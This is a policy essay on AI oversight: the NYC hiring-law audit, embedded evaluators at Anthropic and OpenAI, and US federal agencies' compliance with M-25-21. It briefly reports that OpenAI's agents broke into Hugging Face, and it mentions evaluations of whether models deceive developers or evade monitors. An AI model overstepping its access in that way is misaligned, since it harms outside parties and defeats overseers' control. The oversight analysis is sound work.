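The state comptroller's office then audited how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In its December 2025 report, the office called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*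 (2026).

The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one breach. The comptroller's auditors found 17 possible breaches among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for compliance staff. The auditors showed that the department had missed possible breaches, but these remained unproven, for the same reason that Wright and colleagues could prove none. The department had the most trouble where employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a summary of the comptroller's findings republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Job applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know is being used, so an enforcer that relies on complaints will rarely learn of the employers who disclose least.

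According to DCI Consulting, the department has committed to adopting most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations. More active inspection would help, but it would leave the employers' discretion in place. A better rule would require every employer above a certain size to file a short statement each year, either attaching its audit or explaining why it doesn't need one. Failing to file would then be a breach in itself, and an inspector could check a sample of the explanations. The benefits agency can do the same internally by requiring each department to report every quarter that it runs no unlisted AI systems, instead of assuming that an empty form means there are none.

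### Assessors inside AI companies

Deployers such as the benefits agency can't audit the models they rent, so they depend on what developers disclose. Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models that developers had chosen to share, and saw little of how they trained or monitored them. Developers have begun to let some evaluators work inside their offices.

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text that includes independent evaluation but doesn't explain how to carry it out. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* reports, citing people familiar with the negotiations that followed, that on 5 October Anthropic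 and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over whole reports.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had admitted six staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They have desks, company computers and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

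METR is the only evaluator working on these terms. Reuters describes two lower tiers, in which evaluators see less. Those in the bottom tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. They include SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report.

METR's report of 5 November, on how far AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, shows how the terms work in practice. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) says so at the top and includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing, which is much better than an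 unexplained gap, but they can't check the reasoning and have to trust METR's judgement.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, a non-profit lab that studies model behaviour; and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside models as they run.

| Assessor | Subject | Length and staff | Main limits |
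|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff | Narrow redactions; no access to model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months | Staff remarks need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence before publication |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December | No published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
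| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one very large training run | Not announced | A second, broader study of OpenAI's monitors still depends on agreeing its scope |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Problems that appear inside models during training | Not announced | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. A delay can be reasonable when a report describes a weakness that attackers could use before OpenAI fixes it, but it can also keep bad news from coming out until after the model is released. Apollo's terms, as quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

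These agreements give less access than Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access, although Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Conversations with staff reveal problems an outsider wouldn't think to ask about. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

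Zvi identifies a more serious gap, which is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. To use the distinction from the benefits agency's audit, the assessors mostly test whether particular controls catch bad cases, and nobody from outside checks whether those controls operated all year.

An earlier exercise shows why the contract should require follow-up. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its own agents. They found several weaknesses. OpenAI said it had since repaired all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary.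 The evaluators couldn't independently reveal what OpenAI had redacted, so the November terms are an improvement.

### Whether the law should require them

All of these arrangements are voluntary, and a company could end them if the findings became awkward. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposed legislation that would make them compulsory. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the legislation would require developers of the most advanced models to carry out risk assessments, submit to independent testing and accept evaluators with employee-like access. It would also let the government block models it judged unsafe.

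David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, calls this approach regulatory capture, meaning that a regulated industry bends the rules to its own benefit. The worry is that an expensive approval system would protect the few companies that can already afford it. Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025. In August 2026 he predicted that a proposed testing body would become a "DMV for AI", referring to the US driver-licensing offices known for long queues. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan account in his favour, quotes this prediction. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that he made the same charge against the November plan.

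This concern about cost is fair, but it applies less to evaluators inside labs than to a licence for every model. If only the developers of the most advanced models have to admit evaluators, a small start-up pays nothing until it becomes one of them. The possibility that companies could shape the inspection itself is harder to dismiss. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow while preparing to sell shares to the public. At present the developers choose their evaluators, set the scope and decide what to redact. A law that required evaluators but left those choices to the companies would make a weak inspection look strong. Other critics think even a strong inspection is too little. Representative Greg Casar, for example, wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

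### When the audited party holds the keys

An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient, because the company can hire someone else next year. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies equipment and desks.

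Evaluators that refuse payment from a company still face pressure, because they depend on it for access and may have nothing left to evaluate if they lose it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know this privileged access has drawbacks. In the summer, METR and Redwood investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from confidential material, OpenAI's feedback had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

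There are also too few people to do the work. The Hugging Face investigation was meant to last two days but took six, over three visits, and a fuller set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that there was so much material that the researchers had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Anthropic compares its METR team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure, while six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Bank examiners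 also work for the state, and the bank can't choose them or ask them to leave.

Evaluators' own proposals focus on disclosure. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter that sets minimum conditions, including independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. In October METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about limits on access. Transluce will describe the conditions of its OpenAI pilot using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for evaluators' working conditions. It will also give the unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its limits publicly as an essential term. Developers could adopt all these measures now with little difficulty. The measures help readers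 judge how much to trust a report, but they don't let an evaluator see what a company refuses to show.

Other proposals would change who carries out assessments or who supports the assessors. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have each leading developer engage at least one qualified evaluator to publish a review of its tests and risk reports, while governments and industry set standards for evaluators and make sure they have funding and access. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed US framework, points out that a private market of assessors would have to start from scratch. It suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading developers. The same framework would have NIST's AI centre evaluate models before release but let developers go ahead if the centre missed its deadline,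 so understaffing at the centre could lead to models being released before their evaluations were finished.

For the handful of developers whose models thousands of organisations rely on, assessment by public officials is the better option if the government pays for enough officials, because they don't need the developer to hire them again. No government could staff audits of the many thousands of deployers, so most of them will go on paying their own auditors.

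The benefits agency can still limit the damage this does. The governing board, rather than the head of rent support, should choose the outside firm and agree a fixed fee before the work starts. The contract should run for several years, so that the firm doesn't lose its next job over one critical report. The firm should not sell the agency AI software or advice during that time, and a different firm should take over when the contract ends. The firm should be free to interview any officer in private, and the agency should publish the summary with a list of anything the firm asked to see but did not get.

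## How governments have required oversight, and who complied

No government has enough auditors to inspect every organisation that uses AI, so most have written rules and asked organisations to report on themselves. The US federal government has applied such rules to its own agencies since 2024. The agencies must publish AI inventories, which let outsiders see much of what they did and failed to do.

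### The first attempt, in 2024

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the first set of rules under President Biden. Its *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, covered AI whose output was a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had to follow nine practices for all such AI, including an impact assessment, a test in realistic conditions, an independent evaluation and continued monitoring. Six more applied where rights were at stake, such as telling people when AI had led to a decision against them. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply or stop using the AI, but they could ask OMB for an extension of up to a year.

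Agencies also had to publish a compliance plan by September. Tobin-Miyaji (2024), in *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*, found plans from 31 of 50 agencies, many of which did little more than repeat the memorandum. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which had to describe its barriers to responsible AI use, wrote that it planned to set up a working group to identify them.

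By 16 December 2024, agencies had identified 227 uses that affected rights or safety, and 206 of them (91%) had received extensions, according to the government's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*. *AI in Action*, another government page, gives a more favourable account for the same date, reporting that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of these uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%.

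Both accounts can be true, because a use needed an extension if it lacked even one practice. If agencies had completed each of the nine practices for 80% of uses, and the gaps were randomly distributed, only about 13% of uses would have had all nine. A government will therefore look much better if it reports progress on each practice than if it counts the systems that meet every requirement. The count is more useful to the public, because a system with good training and no monitoring can still do a lot of harm.

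### What the current memorandum requires

President Trump revoked the executive order behind M-24-10 in January 2025. On 3 April, the Office of Management and Budget replaced the memorandum with M-25-21, which also requires agencies to have chief AI officers. The new memorandum merged the two earlier categories into one, high-impact AI, and kept the "principal basis" test. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, privacy, health, safety, critical infrastructure, or access to jobs, housing and government services.

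M-25-21 also lists uses of AI that agencies must presume to be high-impact. The list includes deciding whether someone still qualifies for a benefit, so it would cover the rent-support agent if the benefits agency were American. AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it. But the memorandum excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it would not have covered Robodebt's arithmetic.

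Agencies must apply seven minimum practices to high-impact AI.

| Practice | What M-25-21 requires | What the benefits agency could do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Tests that reflect expected real-world results, and a plan for the risks | Run the agent on 2,000 realistic cases |
| Impact assessment | A record of the purpose, data, costs and likely effects; a review by someone who did not help develop the system; a signature from the person who accepts the risk | Have internal lawyers review the assessment before the executive owner signs it |
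| Ongoing monitoring | Checks for unforeseen problems and for changes in the system or its use | Run the monitor and sample unflagged actions |
| Training | Regular training specific to the system | Have officers practise on past wrongful suspensions |
| Human oversight | Oversight suited to the use and, where practicable, a fail-safe | Hold all suspensions if the monitor fails |
| Appeals | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate | Reconsider a suspension before the rent is due |
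| Feedback | A way for users and the public to comment, where appropriate | Let claimants report a wrong letter by phone |

M-25-21 does not repeat the earlier duties to notify people of adverse decisions and to let them opt out of AI. This weakens the right of appeal, because a claimant who doesn't know that AI was involved can't argue that it made a mistake.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document the seven practices, and had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not comply. M-25-21 provides no extensions, but a chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and certified by the chief AI officer. Agencies must still apply the practices to pilots where practicable, and let people opt in and out where possible. The rules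 do not cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the seven practices.

### What agencies did by the deadline

In their 2025 inventories, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 AI uses, of which 445 were high-impact. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information. Agencies began publishing these inventories in January, and several updated them around the April deadline, so the figure may overstate how much was still missing by then.

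FedScoop reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The table gives the main results.

| Agency | Result in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Listed one high-impact use; said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
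| NASA | Removed uses that fell short; said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, though its inventory showed the independent review as incomplete |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use still lacked some practices |
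| Energy | Relabelled two deployed uses as not high-impact |
| General Services Administration | Published an inventory without risk levels; ended no uses |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services | Published no update and did not reply |

The best evidence that the deadline had an effect is that Veterans Affairs pulled back four of its high-impact uses. It has more of these than any other agency, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses, so the deadline required nothing of them.

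The worst results came from law enforcement, where a mistake can deprive someone of their liberty. In January, the FBI disclosed nine high-impact uses in operation and had not completed any of the requirements for them. In August, the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, had still not posted an update, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). By then the FBI had approved 139 AI uses, up from the 50 in its January inventory. The FBI may still have tested the tools, and its chief AI officer said that a review board tests each one in a variety of environments. Other parts of the department described their assessments as in progress, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. But the public can't check these claims without published records.

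Homeland Security deployed the Mobile Fortify app before finishing its safeguards. Immigration agents use the app to identify people by comparing their faces and fingerprints with government records. They began using it in May 2025. Eight months later, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of Homeland Security, had not completed its impact assessment, a fail-safe or an appeal process, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

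The department published its updated inventory in late July, almost four months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that the department retired several systems, including ICE's "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated how likely immigrants were to abscond while their cases were pending. The deadline may have prompted this, but the department gave no reason. The update also showed that a translation tool used in immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025, though the earlier inventory had listed it as not yet deployed. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, asked what had been happening between April and July with uses for which the department had previously given no information about safeguards.

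### Relabelling

An agency can avoid all seven practices by deciding that a use is not high-impact. That decision is sometimes correct. For example, the Department of Energy relabelled, among other uses, Microsoft's general office assistant at a national laboratory, and most of what such an assistant does has little effect on anyone's rights.

Other cases are more doubtful. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had previously classed as affecting rights or safety, 175 became high-impact and 32 did not. Nine of the 32 were Justice Department law enforcement uses, and the 32 included tools that sort threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Another eight uses became high-impact although agencies had not previously classed them as affecting rights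 or safety.

In the consolidated 2025 inventory, agencies listed 110 AI uses that they had presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. In January, the Department of Homeland Security had 46 such uses and 51 that it accepted as high-impact. One of the 46 was ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that helps immigration officers extract information from records such as warrants. The department reasoned that the tool only produces addresses in a standard format, but a wrong address could still send officers to the wrong home.

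The test is also hard to apply consistently. Brookings found that ICE marked uses as not high-impact when their output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, marked similar uses as high-impact while noting that their output was not the sole basis. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision, and much easier to tell whether it plays any part in one.

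In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for the government, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. OPM reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work supplies the justification for the decision (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*). Anex-Ries welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates will strongly influence who gets the job.

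OPM's argument holds only if officials review the work independently. In the European experiment, biased advice swayed the choices of recruiters and bankers, which gives reason to doubt that officials do. An agency that relies on OPM's reasoning should therefore have to show that its reviewers are independent.

It could do so with a simple experiment. Suppose the benefits agency's agent recommended 400 suspensions a day and officers made every decision. For a few weeks, the agency could hide the recommendation in a random half of the cases. If officers suspended 97% of claimants when they saw the recommendation and 90% when they didn't, the AI would be changing seven decisions in every 100. Once officers saw every recommendation, 28 people a day would lose their payments because of the AI. The agency should treat such a system as high-impact, even though an officer made every decision.

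Calling a system a pilot has much the same effect as relabelling it. In its July update, Homeland Security moved ICE's licence-plate tool back to the pilot stage, although it had listed the tool as operational since September 2025. It also deleted the tool's entries about safeguards, all of which had read "in-progress". M-25-21 doesn't define the "limited scale and duration" required for the pilot exemption. OMB could set a fixed limit, such as 5% of cases for six months, after which the exemption would end automatically.

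### Waivers

Agencies have rarely used waivers. FedScoop found one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Energy Department had waived the independent review of a document search tool. The department had labelled the tool as not high-impact, so it shouldn't have needed the waiver.

Waivers are probably rare because it is easier to relabel a use as not high-impact. For a waiver, the chief AI officer must base the decision on a written risk assessment, report it to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid. To relabel a use, an official must document the decision for the chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary with its reasons. Homeland Security published no reason when it downgraded a tool that lets travellers confirm their identity, and it erased the information it had previously given about safeguards.

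In September 2026, a new Homeland Security directive gave the department's chief AI officer the power to waive any requirement of its AI policy, including the list of prohibited uses. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) quotes Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who objects that a waiver doesn't require independent review, notice to Congress or the public, or an expiry date.

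The officer must consult other officials and document the reasons for a waiver. MeriTalk notes that a waiver cannot override the law or government-wide policy, so M-25-21 still applies. But some of the department's prohibitions go further than M-25-21, and the officer could now lift them where no other law prevents it. These include bans on relying solely on AI to arrest someone or deny a government benefit, and on improper large-scale surveillance. ICE told Wilkinson that its AI remains subject to governance and reporting requirements, but this is little reassurance because one official can waive the requirements set by the department.

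The previous version of the directive required human oversight for AI that affected rights or safety, and for AI used in significant or final decisions. The new version requires it only for AI labelled high-impact, so removing that label from a system now also removes the oversight requirement.

### Completed forms

Staff can fill in every field on the form even if the safeguards don't work. Veterans Affairs completed every field for its 90 uses, but according to Friedler, it gave less detail than in 2024 about how it protects veterans. She acknowledged that the department may still be taking the same precautions without publishing them.

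Others have found entries that were wrong or unsupported. In 2024, GAO reported that Homeland Security did not check whether the uses on its list were AI, and that one of the two cybersecurity uses listed was not AI. The Treasury's inspector general also found undocumented impact assessments at the tax agency.

OMB could ask for results as well as descriptions. The benefits agency could report what share of the wrongful suspensions inserted as tests its monitor and officers stopped, and how many real suspensions claimants overturned on appeal. Veterans Affairs could report how often a diagnostic tool missed a disease in past cases its developer had never seen. Agencies would need to keep some police and security results private, but an independent auditor could still examine them.

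### The case for flexibility and speed

The administration mainly argues that excessive caution also harms the public. M-25-21 tells agencies to remove bureaucratic bottlenecks and match their safeguards to the risk. OPM's chief information officer wrote that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said the usual problem was slow purchasing and security reviews, which leave agencies with outdated technology (FedScoop).

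Brookings supports parts of this case. Agencies start planning their budgets a year and a half before the money is available, so the AI they had in mind may be obsolete by then. A law meant to limit government paperwork can delay an agency's survey of the public by six to nine months, which could hold up the public feedback that M-25-21 requires. Staff who had expanded successful pilots told Brookings that they needed a supportive supervisor to give them room to experiment.

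Local discretion also has advantages, because the people who run a system often know best whether its output matters to a decision. Another reason Homeland Security was late is that it had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days when FedScoop reported on the deadline. But Anex-Ries pointed out that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024.

The argument for speed is strongest against slow budgets, purchasing rules and security reviews, and weaker against the seven practices, which apply to only about 12% of listed uses. The practices do not seem to have held back adoption, as the number of listed uses grew by almost 70% in a year. Part of that growth reflects better reporting, particularly at NASA, which went from 18 uses to 425 mainly because it began to include research. Other agencies listed about 1,000 more uses. OPM reminds agencies that a high-impact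 label does not prohibit them from using the AI.

### Europe, Canada and the UK

Other governments have chosen different tests, duties and penalties.

| | Which AI it covers | Who enforces it | Compliance found |
|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 | AI whose output is a principal basis for a significant decision | OMB can ask for records, but there is no set penalty | More than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some information in the 2025 inventories |
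| EU AI Act | Listed uses, with exceptions such as AI that does not materially influence a decision | National authorities, which can impose fines | The duties for high-risk systems have not started |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Systems that assist or replace human judgement in administrative decisions | The Treasury Board, which oversees federal departments; no fines | A few dozen published assessments, while a 2025 government register lists more than 400 AI systems |
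| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or deal with the public directly | The science and technology department; no fines | 33 published records by January 2025 |

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between developers and deployers. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep any logs they control for at least six months, and suspend use and notify the authorities if they find a serious risk.

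Article 27 requires public bodies and some companies to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must identify who might be harmed, describe how people will oversee the system, and plan what to do if something goes wrong.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, which include hiring, policing and decisions to grant, reduce or withdraw benefits. A European benefits agency that launched a new agent in 2028 would therefore have to comply from the first day. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply, unless the design changes significantly before then.

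The AI Act has the strongest penalties on paper. A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined, so some benefits agencies may face no financial penalty. The EU delayed the duties partly because the technical standards companies need to meet them were not ready. Other governments can expect similar delays if they set a deadline before they have written the standards.

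Canada's 2019 directive requires departments to complete a questionnaire before launching a system and publish the result. The questionnaire assigns the system to one of four impact levels, and at the two highest levels a person must make the final decision. Many of the 400 systems make no decisions about people, so the fact that there are fewer assessments than systems doesn't prove that departments broke the rule. But outsiders can't easily tell which systems should have an assessment.

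Since February 2024, the UK's standard has required central government departments to publish a description of each tool they use, including how people oversee it. A year later, there were only 33 records, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised the slow progress. A published record helps journalists and claimants ask questions, but the standard doesn't require a department to fix or stop a tool that works badly.

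### Voluntary guidance

Many organisations follow voluntary guidance. Tobin-Miyaji found that many US agencies cited NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in their 2024 compliance plans. Tobin-Miyaji considered this a step towards a common approach, but most of these plans did not explain how the agency would apply the framework to any particular system. Singapore's framework for AI agents is also voluntary, and the companies in its case studies describe their own controls.

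Prosecutors can give companies a reason to take voluntary controls seriously. On 3 December 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance that its prosecutors will use to evaluate compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. According to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026), the memo creates no new legal regime. The memo cites White House guidance that companies should have rigorous internal controls, detect problems quickly and fix them.

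A company under investigation would therefore benefit from real records of its monitoring and repairs. But prosecutors look at a company's controls only when they suspect a crime, and many harmful mistakes are not crimes. For example, prosecutors may never contact a private employer whose AI wrongly rejects 500 applicants.

### What a central government has to supply

The American results suggest that agencies need workable definitions, money and shared tools as well as a deadline and a list of practices. Somebody also has to check the agencies' answers and act when those answers fall short.

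Different people applying a good definition to the same system should reach the same answer. Canada's test, whether a system assists or replaces human judgement, is easier to apply than "principal basis" and harder to avoid. It also covers many minor uses, so a government that adopted it would need lighter duties for systems that do little harm. OMB could keep its list of presumed high-impact uses and require an agency that wants to remove a use from the list to publish evidence of how often the AI changes a decision. The definition should also cover simple software such as Robodebt, which used arithmetic and did great damage.

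The work the safeguards require is manageable for a government but can be too much for a single office. If each of the 445 high-impact uses needed 400 hours of testing, assessment and review a year, the total would be 178,000 hours, or about 100 full-time staff. M-25-21 tells agencies to allocate appropriate resources but provides none. The government has a central fund for modernising technology, which supported $51 million of AI projects after a call for proposals two years ago, but it generally expects agencies to repay the money (Brookings). Agencies also need people who understand the systems. In 2024, the government advertised 318 technical jobs that called for AI skills. From the start of 2025 to Brookings' report in April 2026, it advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise.

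Shared tools would help small agencies most. In 2025, the 11 small agencies with inventories averaged about five AI uses, compared with 211 at large agencies, so few of them can justify a specialist team. A central office could provide a standard impact assessment, logging software and test cases. It could also give every AI use a permanent number so that outsiders could follow it from year to year, and cover subjects that individual agencies tend to miss. GAO (2026) compared OMB's guidance with ten privacy challenges that experts had identified and concluded that agencies need more direction on protecting sensitive data.

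Nobody routinely checks what agencies report. In April 2026, a trade news site did more visible checking across the government than any official body. A central audit team could inspect about 45 of the 445 high-impact uses each year, or one in ten, chosen at random. It should also sample the 110 uses that agencies removed from the list, because those have the fewest safeguards and the least documentation. The inspectors should run their own bad cases through each system, as internal audit would at the benefits agency.

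Creating consequences for non-compliance is the hardest part of requiring oversight. M-25-21 requires agencies to stop using non-compliant AI, but it doesn't specify who will make them comply, and it creates no rights that the public could enforce. OMB could tie the rules to the security authorisation that federal software already needs to operate. A high-impact system's authorisation would then expire automatically if its record was incomplete, so officials would have to act to keep the system running rather than to stop it.

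An automatic stop could do harm if, for example, a hospital depended on the tool. This is a good reason to bring back the extensions that M-25-21 dropped. Under M-24-10, an agency that was going to be late had to explain why, describe its temporary safeguards and give OMB a plan. Without extensions, an agency can only stop the system, seek a waiver, relabel the system or miss the deadline without saying so. OMB could allow one six-month extension, publish the reasons and let the authorisation expire when the extension ends.

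## Why comparable controls were adopted slowly or failed to work

Organisations have often introduced monitoring and checks years later than planned, or on time but to little effect. The federal agencies that missed the April 2026 deadline for AI safeguards fit this pattern. Auditors and researchers have closely followed three such controls: a US programme to monitor federal computer networks, a safety checklist for surgical teams, and annual reports on companies' financial controls. Their results can be used to test the explanations people now give for slow progress with AI.

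### What practitioners blame

Rao and colleagues asked participants in NIST's 2025 workshops what made it hard to monitor AI systems in use. Some blamed competition, saying that developers want to move fast even where mistakes do serious harm, and that vendors have little reason to build monitoring that customers won't pay for. Others blamed paperwork. One participant described waiting months for a new employee to start or for approval of field studies, even those exempt from the full rules on human subjects. Several mentioned cost, especially for long agent tasks and for systems that need a human in the loop. Organisations also struggle to hire experts, and one participant warned that those without them may have blind spots and be overconfident. Human review is also hard to scale when a system quickly gains new users and sites.

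These are opinions from anonymous participants. People asked why their monitoring is weak may also find it easier to blame a tight budget than to admit their own neglect.

*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners from 12 companies about how they use AI to develop software. In routine work, seven companies had got no further than AI assistants, four used agents for limited tasks such as reviewing code, and one had several agents working together. Four of the 12 had experiments more advanced than anything in routine use.

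AI agents were held back because they lacked information that was scattered across the company, did poorly on in-house code and languages, and behaved too unpredictably to certify. Confidentiality rules also kept some data away from the most capable models. The companies relied on human review to catch mistakes, but reviewers found it harder to keep up as agents produced more. One safety-regulated company required two people to evaluate each code review. Two participants said that for some complex or niche tasks, writing code from scratch was faster than checking and debugging the AI's version line by line.

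In these companies, the difficulty of checking AI's work slowed its adoption, whereas the NIST participants feared that competition would push AI into use unchecked. Either can happen, depending on whether anyone insists on checking the work. However, the sample was small, seven of the companies were large, and the researchers recruited through professional networks that favoured people who already knew about AI. Software is also easier to check than most work because automated tests reject much of the faulty code, while the benefits agency has no such test for wrongful suspensions.

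### Monitoring federal networks

The closest precedent for an AI oversight layer is Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM), which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up in 2013. Sensors on each agency's network list the hardware and software they find and compare the settings with the required ones. The results go to a dashboard at the agency and then to a federal one. DHS pays for the initial tools, and most agencies pay to run them afterwards. In January 2020, DHS estimated the total cost through 2031 at $10.9 billion.

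DHS planned to introduce CDM in phases. The early target dates below come from *DHS Has Made Limited Progress Implementing the Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation Program* (2021), an audit by the department's inspector general. The June 2018 status comes from GAO's *Federal Information Security*, which covered 23 large civilian agencies.

| Phase | Original target | Position in June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
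| 1. What is on the network | June 2016 | 15 of 23 agencies had done only part of it |
| 2. Who is using the network | September 2016 | 21 of 23 had done part of it or not started |
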